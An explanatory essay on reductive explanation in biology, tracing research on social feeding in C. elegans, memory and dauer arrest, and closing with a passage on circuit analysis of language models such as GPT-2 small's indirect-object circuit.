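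To find the neurons involved, the researchers used a fluorescent protein that lights up where a gene is active. This led them to ASH and ADL, two left-right pairs of neurons that help the worm avoid noxious and toxic chemicals. Destroying these four of the worm's 302 neurons with a laser was enough to turn a social feeder into a solitary one. Either pair alone could support clumping, so a researcher who had killed just one pair might have wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant.

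The most surprising result is that a fault in *osm-3* brought clumping back. Twenty-six sensory neurons need this gene to develop properly, so the fault might have been expected to make the worms even less responsive to whatever makes them clump. The researchers inferred that some neuron that depends on *osm-3* normally works against clumping. They did not know which one, and labelled it XXX in their diagram. The Scientist's report on the article describes the result as a model in which opposing sensory inputs regulate social feeding.

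For worms with a faulty *npr-1* gene, one can turn the model into a yes-or-no rule, much cruder than the original:

clump = ASH or ADL or not XXX

The worms therefore clump if at least one of the two pairs is active or if the opposing neuron is inactive. This rule fits the results of the laser experiments and the effect of losing the *ocr-2* channel. Without the channel, ASH and ADL are inactive and the worms feed alone, but a further fault in *osm-3* also silences XXX, and the worms clump again.

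The rule does not fit *odr-4* so easily. The researchers suggested that the ODR-4 protein acts in ADL, though in the legend to the diagram they wrote only that it "may" do so. If it does, a fault in the gene should leave ASH working and the worms social, just as killing ADL does, but the fault disrupted social feeding. Perhaps the protein also matters in other neurons, or a faulty ADL interferes with clumping in a way that a dead one cannot. Many of the results were also matters of degree, which a yes-or-no rule cannot capture.

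According to Schaffner, this research uses two methods that the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described. In the method of difference, a scientist compares cases that differ in only one respect, such as worms with and without certain neurons. In the method of concomitant variation, the scientist checks whether the effect grows or shrinks with the supposed cause, which is useful when worms clump to different degrees.

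The article also describes explanations that the researchers rejected, as Schaffner's account leads one to expect. One involved the dauer pheromone, a chemical signal that tells young worms when they are crowded and can send them into a dormant stage. Another was that the mutants had stopped producing some stimulus for clumping, rather than losing the ability to detect it. The researchers judged both weaker than a model in which sensory neurons detect something unpleasant about the food.

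### Why Schaffner calls the explanation both reductive and nonreductive

The molecular parts of the model are NPR-1, the channel and ODR-4, while ASH, ADL and XXX are whole cells. The unpleasant stimulus comes from the bacteria, which are outside the worm. Clumping, the behaviour to be explained, strictly belongs to a group, since a single worm cannot form a clump. The diagram includes a photograph of more than 30 worms clumped on a lawn, next to the neurons and proteins that are supposed to explain the clumping.

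Schaffner finds that the explanation meets all three of his conditions. Neurons and proteins are parts of the worm that researchers can remove separately, and clumping is a large-scale outcome. For the third condition, the 2006 paper identifies social feeding with clumping, and the aversive stimulus with "(probably)" the odour of bacteria. The first identity is close to a definition, because researchers needed something they could see and measure, but the second is an empirical claim that experiments could refute.

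That is the reductive side. Schaffner then lists five ways in which the explanation differs from a sweeping reduction, including the three he later repeated in *Behaving*:

1. It does not cover every case. In the same issue of *Nature*, Juliet Coates and de Bono described a second circuit, in which neurons called AQR, PQR and URX monitor the fluid inside the worm's body.
2. It leaves important things unidentified, namely the stimulus and the neuron XXX.
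3. It refers to cells as well as molecules.
4. It compares two outcomes qualitatively and does not derive the behaviour from equations.
5. The researchers set up and tested the model at higher levels. They chose worms by their feeding behaviour, spread them on agar and destroyed whole neurons.

Only the third item directly shows that the explanation depends on something above the molecular level, since an entirely chemical explanation could also have gaps or lack equations. The fifth seems the weakest because it concerns how the researchers tested the model. Physicists test Maxwell's theory with lamps, slits and screens, and nobody counts this against the derivation of optics from it.

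### The single gene and the eight rules

In 1998 *npr-1* looked like an exception to Schaffner's rules, because one gene seemed to control one type of behaviour. Once researchers examined the mechanism, most of the rules turned out to apply.

| Schaffner's rule | Example from social feeding |
|---|---|
| Many genes affect one neuron | ADL depends on *osm-9*, *ocr-2* and apparently *odr-4* |
| One gene affects many neurons | *osm-3* affects 26 |
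| Many neurons affect one behaviour | ASH, ADL, XXX and the body-fluid neurons all influence clumping |
| One neuron affects many behaviours | ASH promotes clumping and also helps the worm to avoid toxic chemicals |
| Genes modify one another's effects | a fault in *osm-3* reverses the effect of a fault in *ocr-2* |
| Chance affects the wiring | about 15 per cent of connections differ from one worm to the next |
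| The environment changes behaviour immediately | solitary worms clump when food runs low |
| The environment changes behaviour over a lifetime | none, because the 2002 model does not deal with learning or upbringing |

Besides regulating feeding, NPR-1 affects how worms avoid heat, tolerate alcohol and resist infection, according to the review *Neuropeptide GPCRs in C. elegans*. Calling its gene "a gene for social feeding" would therefore be misleading, even though changing that gene is enough to change how a worm feeds.

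*Wormwholes* (1998), a commentary on Schaffner's rules, raised a related problem about what a gene explains. Schaffner had discussed *odr-10*, a gene that allows worms to smell the chemical diacetyl, and *Wormwholes* objected that he sometimes treated the behaviour as detecting diacetyl and sometimes as moving towards it. One gene may be essential for detection, but movement requires a huge number of genes to build and run the worm's motor system. Similarly, *npr-1* explains why one strain clumps and another does not, but no worm could join a clump without the genes and neurons that let it crawl and turn.

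The commentary concludes that behaviour is emergent, because nothing about a gene or a neuron would allow anyone to predict it. Schaffner distinguishes several senses of emergence. In the form he calls innocuous, one cannot tell what a whole will do from its parts without knowing how they are connected. The parts of an electronic oscillator, for example, will not oscillate unless someone wires them together correctly. In a strong form, even complete knowledge of the parts and their connections could never explain the whole. The point about single genes and neurons supports only the innocuous form. The 2002 model is some evidence against the strong form, since it connects feeding behaviour with particular neurons working together.

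### What later research added and corrected

In 1998 it was still unknown which molecules activate the receptor NPR-1. De Bono's group looked for them among the worm's neuropeptides, small proteins that carry signals between cells. *Inhibition of Caenorhabditis elegans social feeding by FMRFamide-related peptide activation of NPR-1* (2003) identifies two genes, *flp-18* and *flp-21*, that code for peptides that activate it. When the researchers gave wild social worms many extra copies of *flp-21*, the worms fed alone. Deleting *flp-21* had only part of the effect of losing *npr-1*, so NPR-1 must respond to other peptides as well.

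Research on oxygen then corrected one of the two identities. Schaffner already noted in 2006 that newer articles stressed oxygen, and *A Distributed Chemosensory Circuit for Oxygen Preference in C. elegans*, from the same year, argues that worms clump partly to avoid too much of it. Worms use up oxygen, so a clump contains less of it than the surrounding lawn. Only strains that still strongly avoid high oxygen when food is present form clumps. The valine version of NPR-1 makes oxygen-sensing neurons less active, and worms with this version ignore the high oxygen on a lawn and spread out. In the soil, seeking lower oxygen may help a worm find food, because the bacteria it eats also use up oxygen.

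So the aversive stimulus is at least partly a gas in the air and not an odour from the bacteria. As with the operon's repressor, the researchers had correctly identified many of the causal relations before they knew what the stimulus was.

The largest addition came in 2009, when Bargmann's laboratory at Rockefeller University found that several of the sensory neurons involved are connected to a single pair of neurons, RMG. Rockefeller University's *Research defines neurons that control sociability in worms* reports that worms from social strains failed to congregate after a laser had killed their RMG neurons. Worms with a faulty copy of *npr-1* also changed from social to solitary feeding when researchers put a highly active version of the gene into RMG alone. Because clumping stops both when RMG is missing and when it contains an active NPR-1 receptor, these results are strong evidence that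 the receptor prevents clumping largely by quietening RMG.

The review *Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* compares the circuit to a wheel, with RMG as the hub and the sensory neurons as spokes. Gap junctions, channels that join two cells directly, carry electrical signals between RMG and the sensory neurons. In social strains, high RMG activity strengthens the response of the ASK neurons, which detect pheromones. Social hermaphrodites then approach pheromones at concentrations that repel solitary ones. The 2002 article had ranked a pheromone explanation below its preferred model, but pheromones were now included as one influence among several.

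The discovery of RMG's role added a step, absent from the 2002 model, between the sensory neurons and the behaviour. RMG is not the missing neuron that the model marked XXX, because that neuron was supposed to work against clumping, whereas worms need RMG to clump.

The wiring of the RMG neurons suggests that they are less specialised than Bargmann's description of them as "the world's simplest social brain" implies. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (2024) found that RMG sends chemical signals to more partners than any other neuron in the worm. Many of these signals go to the system that moves the head. A cell with so many connections presumably affects much besides feeding, as one would expect from Schaffner's rules.

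The valine version of *npr-1*, found in solitary worms, is a mutation that arose in captivity, in the standard laboratory strain, N2. The 1998 article had attributed the two feeding styles to natural variation in the gene. In 2003, before later research traced the mutation to the laboratory, de Bono's group compared related species and concluded that the phenylalanine version was probably older, so that solitary feeding had evolved from social feeding. Schaffner reported that some insect researchers found this implausible, because they expected social behaviour to evolve later. The valine version gives worms a large advantage under laboratory conditions, even when researchers suppress the difference in feeding, so the mutation probably spread because of some other effect of the gene.

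The experiments that swapped the two versions still show that the amino acid at position 215 changes how worms feed. But the comparison is between wild worms and a strain whose solitary feeding arose by accident in laboratory breeding. The 2002 article speculated that the complex control of social feeding evolved because of a tension between cooperation and competition. That may be true, but the existence of a solitary strain is no longer evidence for it.

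Calabro and Peters (2026) made the most recent addition to the explanation in *Gap junctional communication in the intestine affects social feeding behavior via FLP-21*. They studied *inx-16*, a gene that codes for part of the gap junctions between intestinal cells. When a worm feeds, a wave of calcium travels through these junctions along the intestine and triggers the movements of digestion. Worms without a working copy of *inx-16* clump more.

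Calabro and Peters then tested whether the gene interacts with others that affect feeding. The usual reasoning is that if two genes act independently, breaking both should combine the effects of breaking each, and any other result means they may belong to the same pathway. They found an interaction with *npr-1* and *flp-21* but none with *daf-7*, which also regulates the oxygen-sensing network. They concluded that signals from the gut to the nervous system influence whether worms feed socially.

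This evidence is weaker than the evidence for RMG. The finding comes from a very short report, and a genetic interaction does not show what travels from the intestine to the neurons. The review *Family of FLP Peptides in Caenorhabditis elegans and Related Nematodes* describes a pathway that may be the link, which worms use when oxygen is low. Sensory neurons release serotonin, a neuron in the pharynx (the worm's throat) responds by releasing the FLP-21 peptide, and the peptide acts on neurons that have NPR-1. It is unclear whether signals from the intestine join this pathway.

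More than two decades of research have made the explanation of social feeding more complete, but not more purely molecular. Researchers have added more molecules to it, along with a hub neuron, the oxygen inside a clump of worms and, if the result about the intestine holds up, an organ.

### The laboratory conditions that still matter

Nearly all of these experiments used worms on flat agar with a lawn of *E. coli*. Even there, "solitary" and "social" describe only how a strain behaves in good conditions. According to the same review of FLP peptides, the solitary N2 strain also clumps when the worms are crowded, food is short or oxygen is low. Worms with the phenylalanine version clump without these stresses. So the amino acid seems to change the conditions under which worms clump rather than their ability to do so.

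The bacterial lawn is part of the cause. A layer of *E. coli* on agar uses oxygen faster than oxygen can spread through it, so the bacteria feed the worms and also affect how much oxygen they encounter. A thicker lawn, or different bacteria, might change the worms' behaviour without any change in their genes. The worms could also behave differently in soil, where oxygen varies from place to place and bacteria grow in pockets.

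*Variation in Social Feeding Behaviors and Interactions Among Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (2025) reports that social feeding varies surprisingly widely among wild worms, though they generally feed more socially than N2. It also notes that nobody has properly established the costs and benefits of feeding in groups. If the valine version arose in the laboratory, the amino acid at position 215 cannot explain why some wild strains are more social than others. The best-understood part of the explanation therefore applies mainly to the difference between N2 and wild worms.

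## Whether a local explanation is already a reduction

The best-supported part of the explanation of social feeding traces a difference in behaviour to a single amino acid, but only for worms on laboratory agar. Schaffner called explanations of this kind fragmentary. The philosopher John Bickle thinks that neuroscientists who produce similar explanations have already achieved reductions. Synthese published papers by both men in one issue (Kistler, 2006, *New perspective on reduction and emergence in physics, biology and psychology*). Other philosophers think that biologists don't need to ask whether a local explanation is a reduction, or that the question has no single answer.

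### Bickle's ruthless reductionism

Bickle began with formal models of reduction, as Schaffner did. In the 1990s he treated a theory as a collection of mathematical models and developed a measure of how much a reduction corrects the older theory. The method is to build an image of the old theory inside the new one, then measure how far the new theory's models must be stretched to reach it, which is a little for a smooth reduction and a lot for a near-replacement. Schaffner's model lacks a measure of this kind, and Bickle thought his could easily be adapted to it. But Bickle (2012), in *Structuralist Contributions*, explains that he stopped using such models for neuroscience because working neuroscientists do not produce or compare theories of this sort. He turned instead to experiments that the scientists regard as reductive.

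One of his main examples is a 1997 study of memory in mice by Ted Abel and colleagues in Eric Kandel's laboratory. It builds on research into long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between nerve cells after they have been active. The increase fades unless the receiving cell makes new proteins. In outline, the cell does so as follows:

1. Activity at the connection raises the amount of a small messenger molecule, cAMP, inside the cell.
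2. cAMP binds to the regulatory parts of an enzyme called protein kinase A (PKA), which then release the enzyme's active parts.
3. The active parts travel to the cell's nucleus and, through a protein called CREB, switch on certain genes.
4. Some of the resulting proteins keep the enzyme active, and others rebuild the connection so that it stays strong.

Abel's group bred mice whose forebrain cells made too many of the regulatory parts. The surplus recaptures the active parts before they reach the nucleus. If this pathway also turns short-term memories into long-term ones, the mice should learn normally but remember poorly the next day.

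The researchers put each mouse in an unfamiliar cage for two minutes, played a tone for 30 seconds and then gave the mouse a shock. A frightened mouse freezes, so the time it later spends frozen indicates how well it remembers. Memory of the cage depends on a brain region called the hippocampus, while memory of the tone depends on the amygdala, where the added gene was less active.

| What the altered mice had to remember | One hour later | One day later |
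|---|---|---|
| The cage | normal | less than half the normal freezing time |
| The tone | normal | normal |

The results matched the prediction. The altered mice responded normally to the tone, so they had probably not become worse at hearing, paying attention or freezing.

Bickle summarises the method as "intervene molecularly and track behaviorally". Scientists use theories to choose which molecule to alter and which behaviour to measure, but the reduction itself links a molecular pathway to a measured behaviour and requires no derivation or corrected theory.

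A referee for Bickle's paper objected that an experiment of this kind shows that PKA makes a difference to memory, but a reduction seems to require that the pathway is part of what remembering consists in. Bickle replies that scientists don't draw this distinction and that philosophers shouldn't impose it on them. He adds that scientists use control experiments to separate relevant molecules from irrelevant ones. For example, a 2007 study found that the CREB pathway mattered for memory, but another pathway, equally active in the same neurons, did not.

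The reply leaves part of the problem unsolved. Suppose that keeping ordinary mice awake after training produced exactly the results in the table. Well-designed controls would confirm that sleep matters for memory, but nobody would conclude that memory of the cage reduces to sleep. Bickle concedes that his controls do not quite draw the distinction philosophers want. His example is more convincing than the sleep example because researchers also know much of what PKA does inside the cells that store the memory. They learned this from the whole body of research on the pathway and could not have learned it from one intervention.

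### A reduction that stays in the laboratory

Bickle also claims, more broadly, that the same pathway explains this kind of long-term potentiation throughout the mammalian hippocampus, including in animals outside the laboratory. The philosopher Jacqueline Sullivan argued in 2009 that the experiments do not justify this. To detect a molecular effect reliably, researchers remove most of the variation that animals normally face, and the more they remove, the less they can infer about animals that still face it. Other research has found several molecular routes to long-term potentiation, and the PKA pathway also operates in cells that have nothing to do with memory.

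Arciszewski (2013), in *Reducing the Dauer Larva*, accepts this criticism but argues that a reduction doesn't need the broader claim. On his account, to achieve a reduction, a molecular model needs to cover only the causes biologists have demonstrated, and only within an experimental background others can replicate. The model then reduces the effect measured in the dish.

His example is again *C. elegans*. When conditions are bad, a young worm can enter dauer arrest, an alternative larval stage in which it can survive for months instead of the usual two to three weeks. Starting in the 1970s, Donald Riddle's laboratory varied the worms' conditions to find out what sends them into this stage. By 2011, biologists had reported only four changes to standard laboratory conditions that have a significant effect.

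| Change | Effect on the worms | Molecular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the food | many more enter arrest | signalling falls in sensory neurons that detect food |
| Raise the temperature to 27°C | many more enter arrest than at 15–25°C | signalling falls in several neurons |
| Add the pheromone that indicates crowding | at high doses, all enter arrest, even with plenty of food | the pheromone reduces signalling in the sensory neurons |
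| Remove cholesterol | a few enter arrest, even with food | the worm lacks the raw material for a hormone |

All four explanations lead to the same hormone, dafachronic acid. The enzyme DAF-9 makes it from cholesterol in a pair of cells, which make less when signals from the sensory neurons weaken. (Biologists call these the XXX cells, but they are not the unidentified neuron marked XXX in the model of social feeding.) The hormone spreads through the body and binds to a receptor, DAF-12. If no hormone is bound to DAF-12 at the critical time, the receptor shuts down normal development and starts the dauer programme.

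The model also explains the timing. A worm that lacks the hormone late in its first larval stage enters a preliminary stage, from which it can still return to normal growth. If the shortage continues past the next moult, the worm is committed to arrest.

This is a strong case for the view that a local explanation can be a reduction. The molecular model covers every cause in the biological one, and it connects a worm's response to crowding with its need for cholesterol, which biologists explain separately. The case also largely avoids the complaint that any explanation can look complete if one narrows what it has to explain, because Riddle's group had established the effects of food, temperature and pheromone by the mid-1980s, before researchers had worked out most of the molecular pathway. Cholesterol is a partial exception, since the report that Arciszewski cites for its effect dates from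 2001.

The model mentions cells as well as molecules, so one might object that it is an interlevel explanation. Arciszewski replies that the XXX cells matter only because they make the hormone. When a researcher destroys them, the relevant change is the loss of the hormone, as it is when a farmer castrates an animal. This reply is convincing for a substance that diffuses through the whole body, because an experimenter could in principle supply the hormone without the cells. It would be less convincing for the RMG neurons in social feeding, which appear to matter because of which other neurons they connect to, and adding a chemical to the dish would not replace those connections.

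Arciszewski traces his approach to the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, who argued in 1956 that a reduction must preserve an older theory's observations but not its laws. Schaffner's GRR model sets a similar condition for theories that scientists replace, such as the phlogiston theory, so preserving the experimental results is not enough to distinguish a reduction from a replacement. Biologists went further in the dauer case by keeping the original phenomenon, a larva's arrest in response to its surroundings, and identifying the molecules that produce it.

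### The mechanist alternative

The disagreement so far is about how much an explanation must achieve to count as a reduction, a question many philosophers of biology have stopped asking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson set theory reduction aside in a 1993 book and studied how scientists discover mechanisms. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the best-known definition of a mechanism in 2000. As Faucher summarises it in his reply to Schaffner, a mechanism consists of things and their activities, organised so that they regularly lead from a starting state to a finishing state.

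An ideal description of a mechanism has no missing steps. Scientists usually begin with a sketch, which has gaps, and fill them in later. The 2002 model of social feeding was a sketch because it contained an unidentified neuron and an uncertain stimulus. Scientists also have to decide how many levels of detail to include. They stop when a further level is unavailable or would not help answer their question, and different fields stop at different levels.

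If this is right, it is more useful to ask which steps a local explanation is missing and whether a lower level would supply them than to ask whether it is already a reduction. The second question doesn't help anyone improve the explanation. Sometimes a higher level would supply the missing steps, as in Faucher's example of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp suggested that some children need more play than modern life allows them, and that play helps to develop the frontal lobes, which are involved in attention and planning. To explain the disorder, a researcher would first have to move up a level, to how schools and families restrict play, and could then move down to what play does to the brain. Faucher calls this approach "augmentationist" because it adds the environment to the explanation.

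Faucher leaves open whether Panksepp was right, and the play therapy study he cites used rats with damaged frontal lobes. The example still illustrates a possible kind of explanation. Faucher agrees that scientists should find out how play affects the brain's molecules, but he sees no reason to regard the molecular level as more real than the others. Which level is useful depends on the question. Molecules help explain why some memories last for minutes and others for years, but we don't need them to explain why old couples remember more of their shared past when someone interviews them together.

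Progress can also come from changing the kind of explanation. Children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have trouble with spatial tasks but seem to recognise faces normally. Researchers had therefore inferred that one part of the brain was damaged and another intact. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith found that these children recognise faces differently, relying more on single features than on the face as a whole. She concluded that their brains develop differently from the start. Faucher notes that this complicates Schaffner's distinction between field elements and preferred model, because Karmiloff-Smith was rejecting an assumption of the field, not just proposing a new model within it.

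The mechanist approach describes research better than either a derivation or Bickle's intervention does on its own. It makes the word "reduction" less important, but researchers still need to show that a mechanism found in one setting also operates in another, because a sketch with every gap filled in might apply only to one strain of mouse.

### Three aspects of a reductive explanation

Hüttemann and Love (2011), in *Aspects of Reductive Explanation in Biological Science*, keep the word but reject the idea that an explanation must either be a reduction or not. They distinguish three aspects:

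- Intrinsicality: the explanation uses only what is inside the system. Researchers have to say where the system's boundary lies.
- Fundamentality: the explanation uses only things or properties at a lower level than the thing explained. Researchers also have to say which ones count as lower.
- Temporality: the explanation relates the parts at one time to the whole at a later time.

The third aspect matters because parts can enter and leave a system. In physics, one can often find a gas's energy by adding up the energies of its molecules at a single moment. But an embryo's heart gets its shape partly from the blood that has flowed through it. The blood cells were inside the heart when they affected it, but they may be elsewhere by the time it has its final shape.

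Once time is included, an explanation can succeed on one aspect and fail on another. For example, a hormone from outside the heart can make it beat faster. The hormone is a molecule, so an explanation that cites it is still at a lower level, but the hormone comes from outside the system. A reductionist can respond by treating the whole body as the system, which brings the hormone inside. Hüttemann and Love point out that this changes the question. The parts of the heart alone still do not explain why it sped up.

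Their main example is protein folding. A cell builds a protein as a chain of amino acids, which must fold into a particular shape before it can work. In 1958 Francis Crick proposed that the order of the amino acids probably determines the fold without any special mechanism. Christian Anfinsen's group supported this proposal by unfolding an enzyme in a test tube and finding that it refolded correctly. The enzyme could not have found its shape by random search, because there are too many possibilities. Anfinsen estimated that a chain of 149 amino acids could take at least 4¹⁴⁹ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁸⁹.

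Many other proteins don't refold so easily. In a crowded cell they often need chaperones, proteins that shield an unfinished chain or guide its folding. Some chains with mutations that would otherwise prevent correct folding still fold properly if the cell makes extra chaperones. So the amino acids in the chain don't fully explain how it folds in the cell.

This explanation fails on both intrinsicality and fundamentality. Chaperones are outside the chain, and they work because they are already folded, a property that the separate amino acids lack. Explaining the chaperones by their own amino acids would not solve the problem, because chaperones need other chaperones to fold. The failure shows only that the original reductive explanation was wrong about which molecules are needed, and it does not make folding mysterious, since everything involved is a molecule.

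Predicting a protein's final shape from its sequence can succeed even though the causal explanation of folding fails. This contrast has become sharper since 2011, because DeepMind's AlphaFold programs now predict the shapes of a great many proteins from their sequences and those of related proteins, but do not describe how a chain folds in a living cell.

The same distinctions can be applied to the cases from Bickle and Arciszewski.

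| Explanation | System | Only things inside it? | Only lower-level things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKA and memory of the cage | mouse | yes | yes |
| A hormone speeds up the heart | heart | no | yes |
| Pheromone sends a larva into arrest | worm | no | yes |
| Chaperones help a chain to fold | amino acid chain | no | no |

The entry for memory takes the training as given and explains only why the altered mice later differ from normal ones. If the question were why a mouse fears the cage, the explanation would have to include the shock, which came from outside the mouse. The dauer case shows why philosophers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to call an explanation a reduction. Arciszewski emphasises that the explanation is molecular. Someone who expected a worm's parts to explain its development could object that food, heat and other worms' pheromones are not parts of the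 worm.

### What Schaffner gave up

Schaffner's 2006 paper ends by comparing his analysis of research articles with Bickle's view and the mechanists', and partly agrees with each. He and Bickle both look for reductions in particular experiments. According to Arciszewski, Schaffner accepts that a limited reduction is possible under controlled conditions, but objects to extending it to every case of long-term potentiation. Schaffner's explanation of social feeding also includes whole neurons and the environment, whereas Bickle wants the explanation to come from molecules.

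Schaffner was closer to the mechanists, as their history would suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their movement largely to programmes at Chicago and Pittsburgh and counts Schaffner among the people involved. Both he and they expect explanations to have gaps and to span several levels, but he also explicitly requires identities between levels. Faucher called Schaffner's account of how scientists explain things "quite adequate".

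The fate of the GRR model is less clear. Schaffner's remark in Paris about fully axiomatised sciences could mean that he had come to see it as a model of something that never happens. Faucher accepted this reading "in a way", since the model had never described research, but found it more plausible that Schaffner had lost confidence in systematic reductions. Faucher added that if sweeping reductions are a myth, there is no need to spend time on a model of them.

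Schaffner defended the model again in *Ernest Nagel and Reduction* (2012), using optics as his example. This defense supports Faucher's second reading but not his conclusion that the model had become unnecessary. Schaffner gave up his forecast that detailed research would eventually bring biology into line with the model, and he stopped requiring a derivation before calling an explanation partly reductive. But he kept the model as a standard for the rare cases in which both theories are explicit enough to test.

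That is a substantial retreat, because Schaffner had used genetics as a main example of the model and ended up defending it with physics. Winther thinks the model has an internal conflict but still finds it useful for drawing attention to the ideals that guide a search for derivations. The retreat also left Schaffner closer to Bickle than their labels suggest, because both kept a formal model for finished sciences and used a different account for current research. Bickle still thinks that formal relations between theories may hold at the end of a long scientific development, but he calls it speculation to say that psychology and neuroscience will reach that point.

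### What is at stake besides the word

Part of this dispute is about what "reduction" means, which no further experiment on Abel's mice would settle. The mice provide at least part of a reduction if the word means explaining a behaviour by molecules inside the animal, but not if it means deriving one theory from another. Wimsatt distinguishes three activities that people call reductionist. He considers two of them legitimate, reduction between successive theories and reduction between levels. He thinks the third, eliminativism, which tries to do away with the higher-level things altogether, is generally a mistake.

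Explanations can also seem to compete when they answer different questions. Brigandt (2011), in *Explanation in Biology*, argues that we need to know what scientists are trying to explain before we can decide whether their explanations conflict. A molecular biologist's explanation of how a larva enters dauer arrest does not conflict with an ecologist's explanation of why worms with this ability leave more offspring.

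The philosophers' substantive disagreement is about whether a result holds outside the conditions in which researchers demonstrated it. Bickle extends the PKA result to a whole class of events in mammalian brains. Schaffner and Sullivan think this goes beyond the evidence. Arciszewski limits the reduction of dauer arrest to the laboratory and admits that it does not explain every case in the wild. But he argues that molecular models apply more widely than biological ones, because chemists can study the same interactions in other organisms and in test tubes.

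He is right about the chemistry. If a hormone binds to a receptor in a worm, it will probably bind to the same receptor in a test tube under similar conditions. But the effect of the binding on the organism may differ. The receptor could control a different set of genes in another species, or another pathway could compensate when the hormone is missing. In the PKA pathway, for example, the same molecules do unrelated jobs in different cells. Showing that a molecular interaction occurs in a new setting therefore does not show that it explains the same behaviour there.

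Schaffner's view of biological theories fits this evidence better than Bickle's. Schaffner thought biologists extend a model from one organism to another by analogy, so they have to check whether the new organism is similar in the ways that matter. To check this for the memory experiment, researchers could block PKA in other strains of mice, use tasks that don't involve fear, and test animals raised in more varied surroundings. If the effect appeared only in the original strain and task, Abel's group would still have explained why their mice forgot the cage, but Bickle would have little reason to call the result a reduction of memory.

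## How much of a neural network's behaviour a circuit explains

Abel's group altered one enzyme in mice and measured what the animals forgot. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can intervene far more freely, because they can read and overwrite every number inside a network while it runs. But how much of a network's behaviour a circuit seems to explain still depends on which behaviour they choose to measure, which inputs they use, and what they substitute for the parts they remove.

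Most of this research concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. The models discussed here are transformers, which combine two main kinds of component. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its attention pattern describes how strongly it draws on each earlier token. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a block of simple units, called neurons, that processes the information at each token's position separately.

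A circuit consists of some of a neural network's components and the connections between them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents circuits as a way to explain how components work together across layers, which studying components one at a time misses. It adds that other approaches exist. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described some small networks as machines that move through a fixed set of states.

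### Finding and testing a circuit

A typical analysis goes as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that call for it, and a score for how well the model does. The prompts and their frequencies make up the input distribution.
2. Switch off or replace components and record how the score changes.
3. Keep the components that matter and work out what each one does.
4. Switch off everything else and test what remains.

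To switch off a component, researchers have to replace its output with something else. The simplest replacement is zero, but later components may depend on the usual output, so a zero can disrupt processes unrelated to the behaviour. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt.

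Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the chosen inputs. If M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else switched off, and F is the average score over the prompts, then

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M)

The ideal value is 1, or 100 per cent. A higher value also means the circuit has failed, because it outperforms the model it is supposed to reproduce.

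Faithfulness can be perfect even if the circuit leaves out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical pathways, either of which can do the whole task. A circuit with only one of them gets full marks. But if an experimenter removes that pathway from both the circuit and the model, the circuit stops working and the model carries on. Completeness rules out such cases by requiring that, for every group K of the circuit's components,

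|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. Minimality is the opposite safeguard, against unnecessary parts. For each component, there must be some group of other components such that removing the component as well as the group changes the circuit's score substantially. In the example, a circuit with both pathways is minimal, although one can only see that a pathway matters after removing the other.

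### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

These three criteria come from the best-known circuit analysis, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It examines how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers made their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled in with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

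This score compares only the two names, so it covers only part of what the model does with such sentences. The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49 per cent, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 per cent of prompts right on the same task. That is much lower than 99.3 per cent, probably because an answer counts as right only if the correct name scores higher than every other token. A circuit for the difference between the two names' logits can explain why the model ranks Mary above John, but not why it predicts a name at all.

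Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anne gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar as the originals but no single right answer. The ablation therefore removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the information that a name would fit at the end.

They then worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct effect on the logits with the effect it had when the model ran on a sentence with three names, and measured how far the score fell. After finding the heads that most affected the output, they looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on towards the start of the model. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

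| Class | Heads | Apparent function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | detect that a name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | detect the same thing by a different route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
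| Backup name movers | 8 | take over if the name movers stop working |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the score of the correct name |

Together, the heads appear to carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. The evidence for some of these functions is quite direct. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's five most promoted tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

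The circuit scored 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. These scores correspond to odds of about 22 to 1 and 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. The circuit contains 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads. The paper's figure is 1.1 per cent because it counts each head separately at every token position, and a head belongs to the circuit only at particular positions.

The circuit did less well on completeness. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible groups to remove, so the researchers could only test a sample. Removing random groups or whole classes of heads revealed no large gaps between the circuit and the full model. But when the researchers searched for groups that would produce large gaps, they found some whose removal had effects on the two that differed by up to 3.09 points, nearly the entire original score. Most of these groups mixed heads from several classes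 and had no obvious interpretation.

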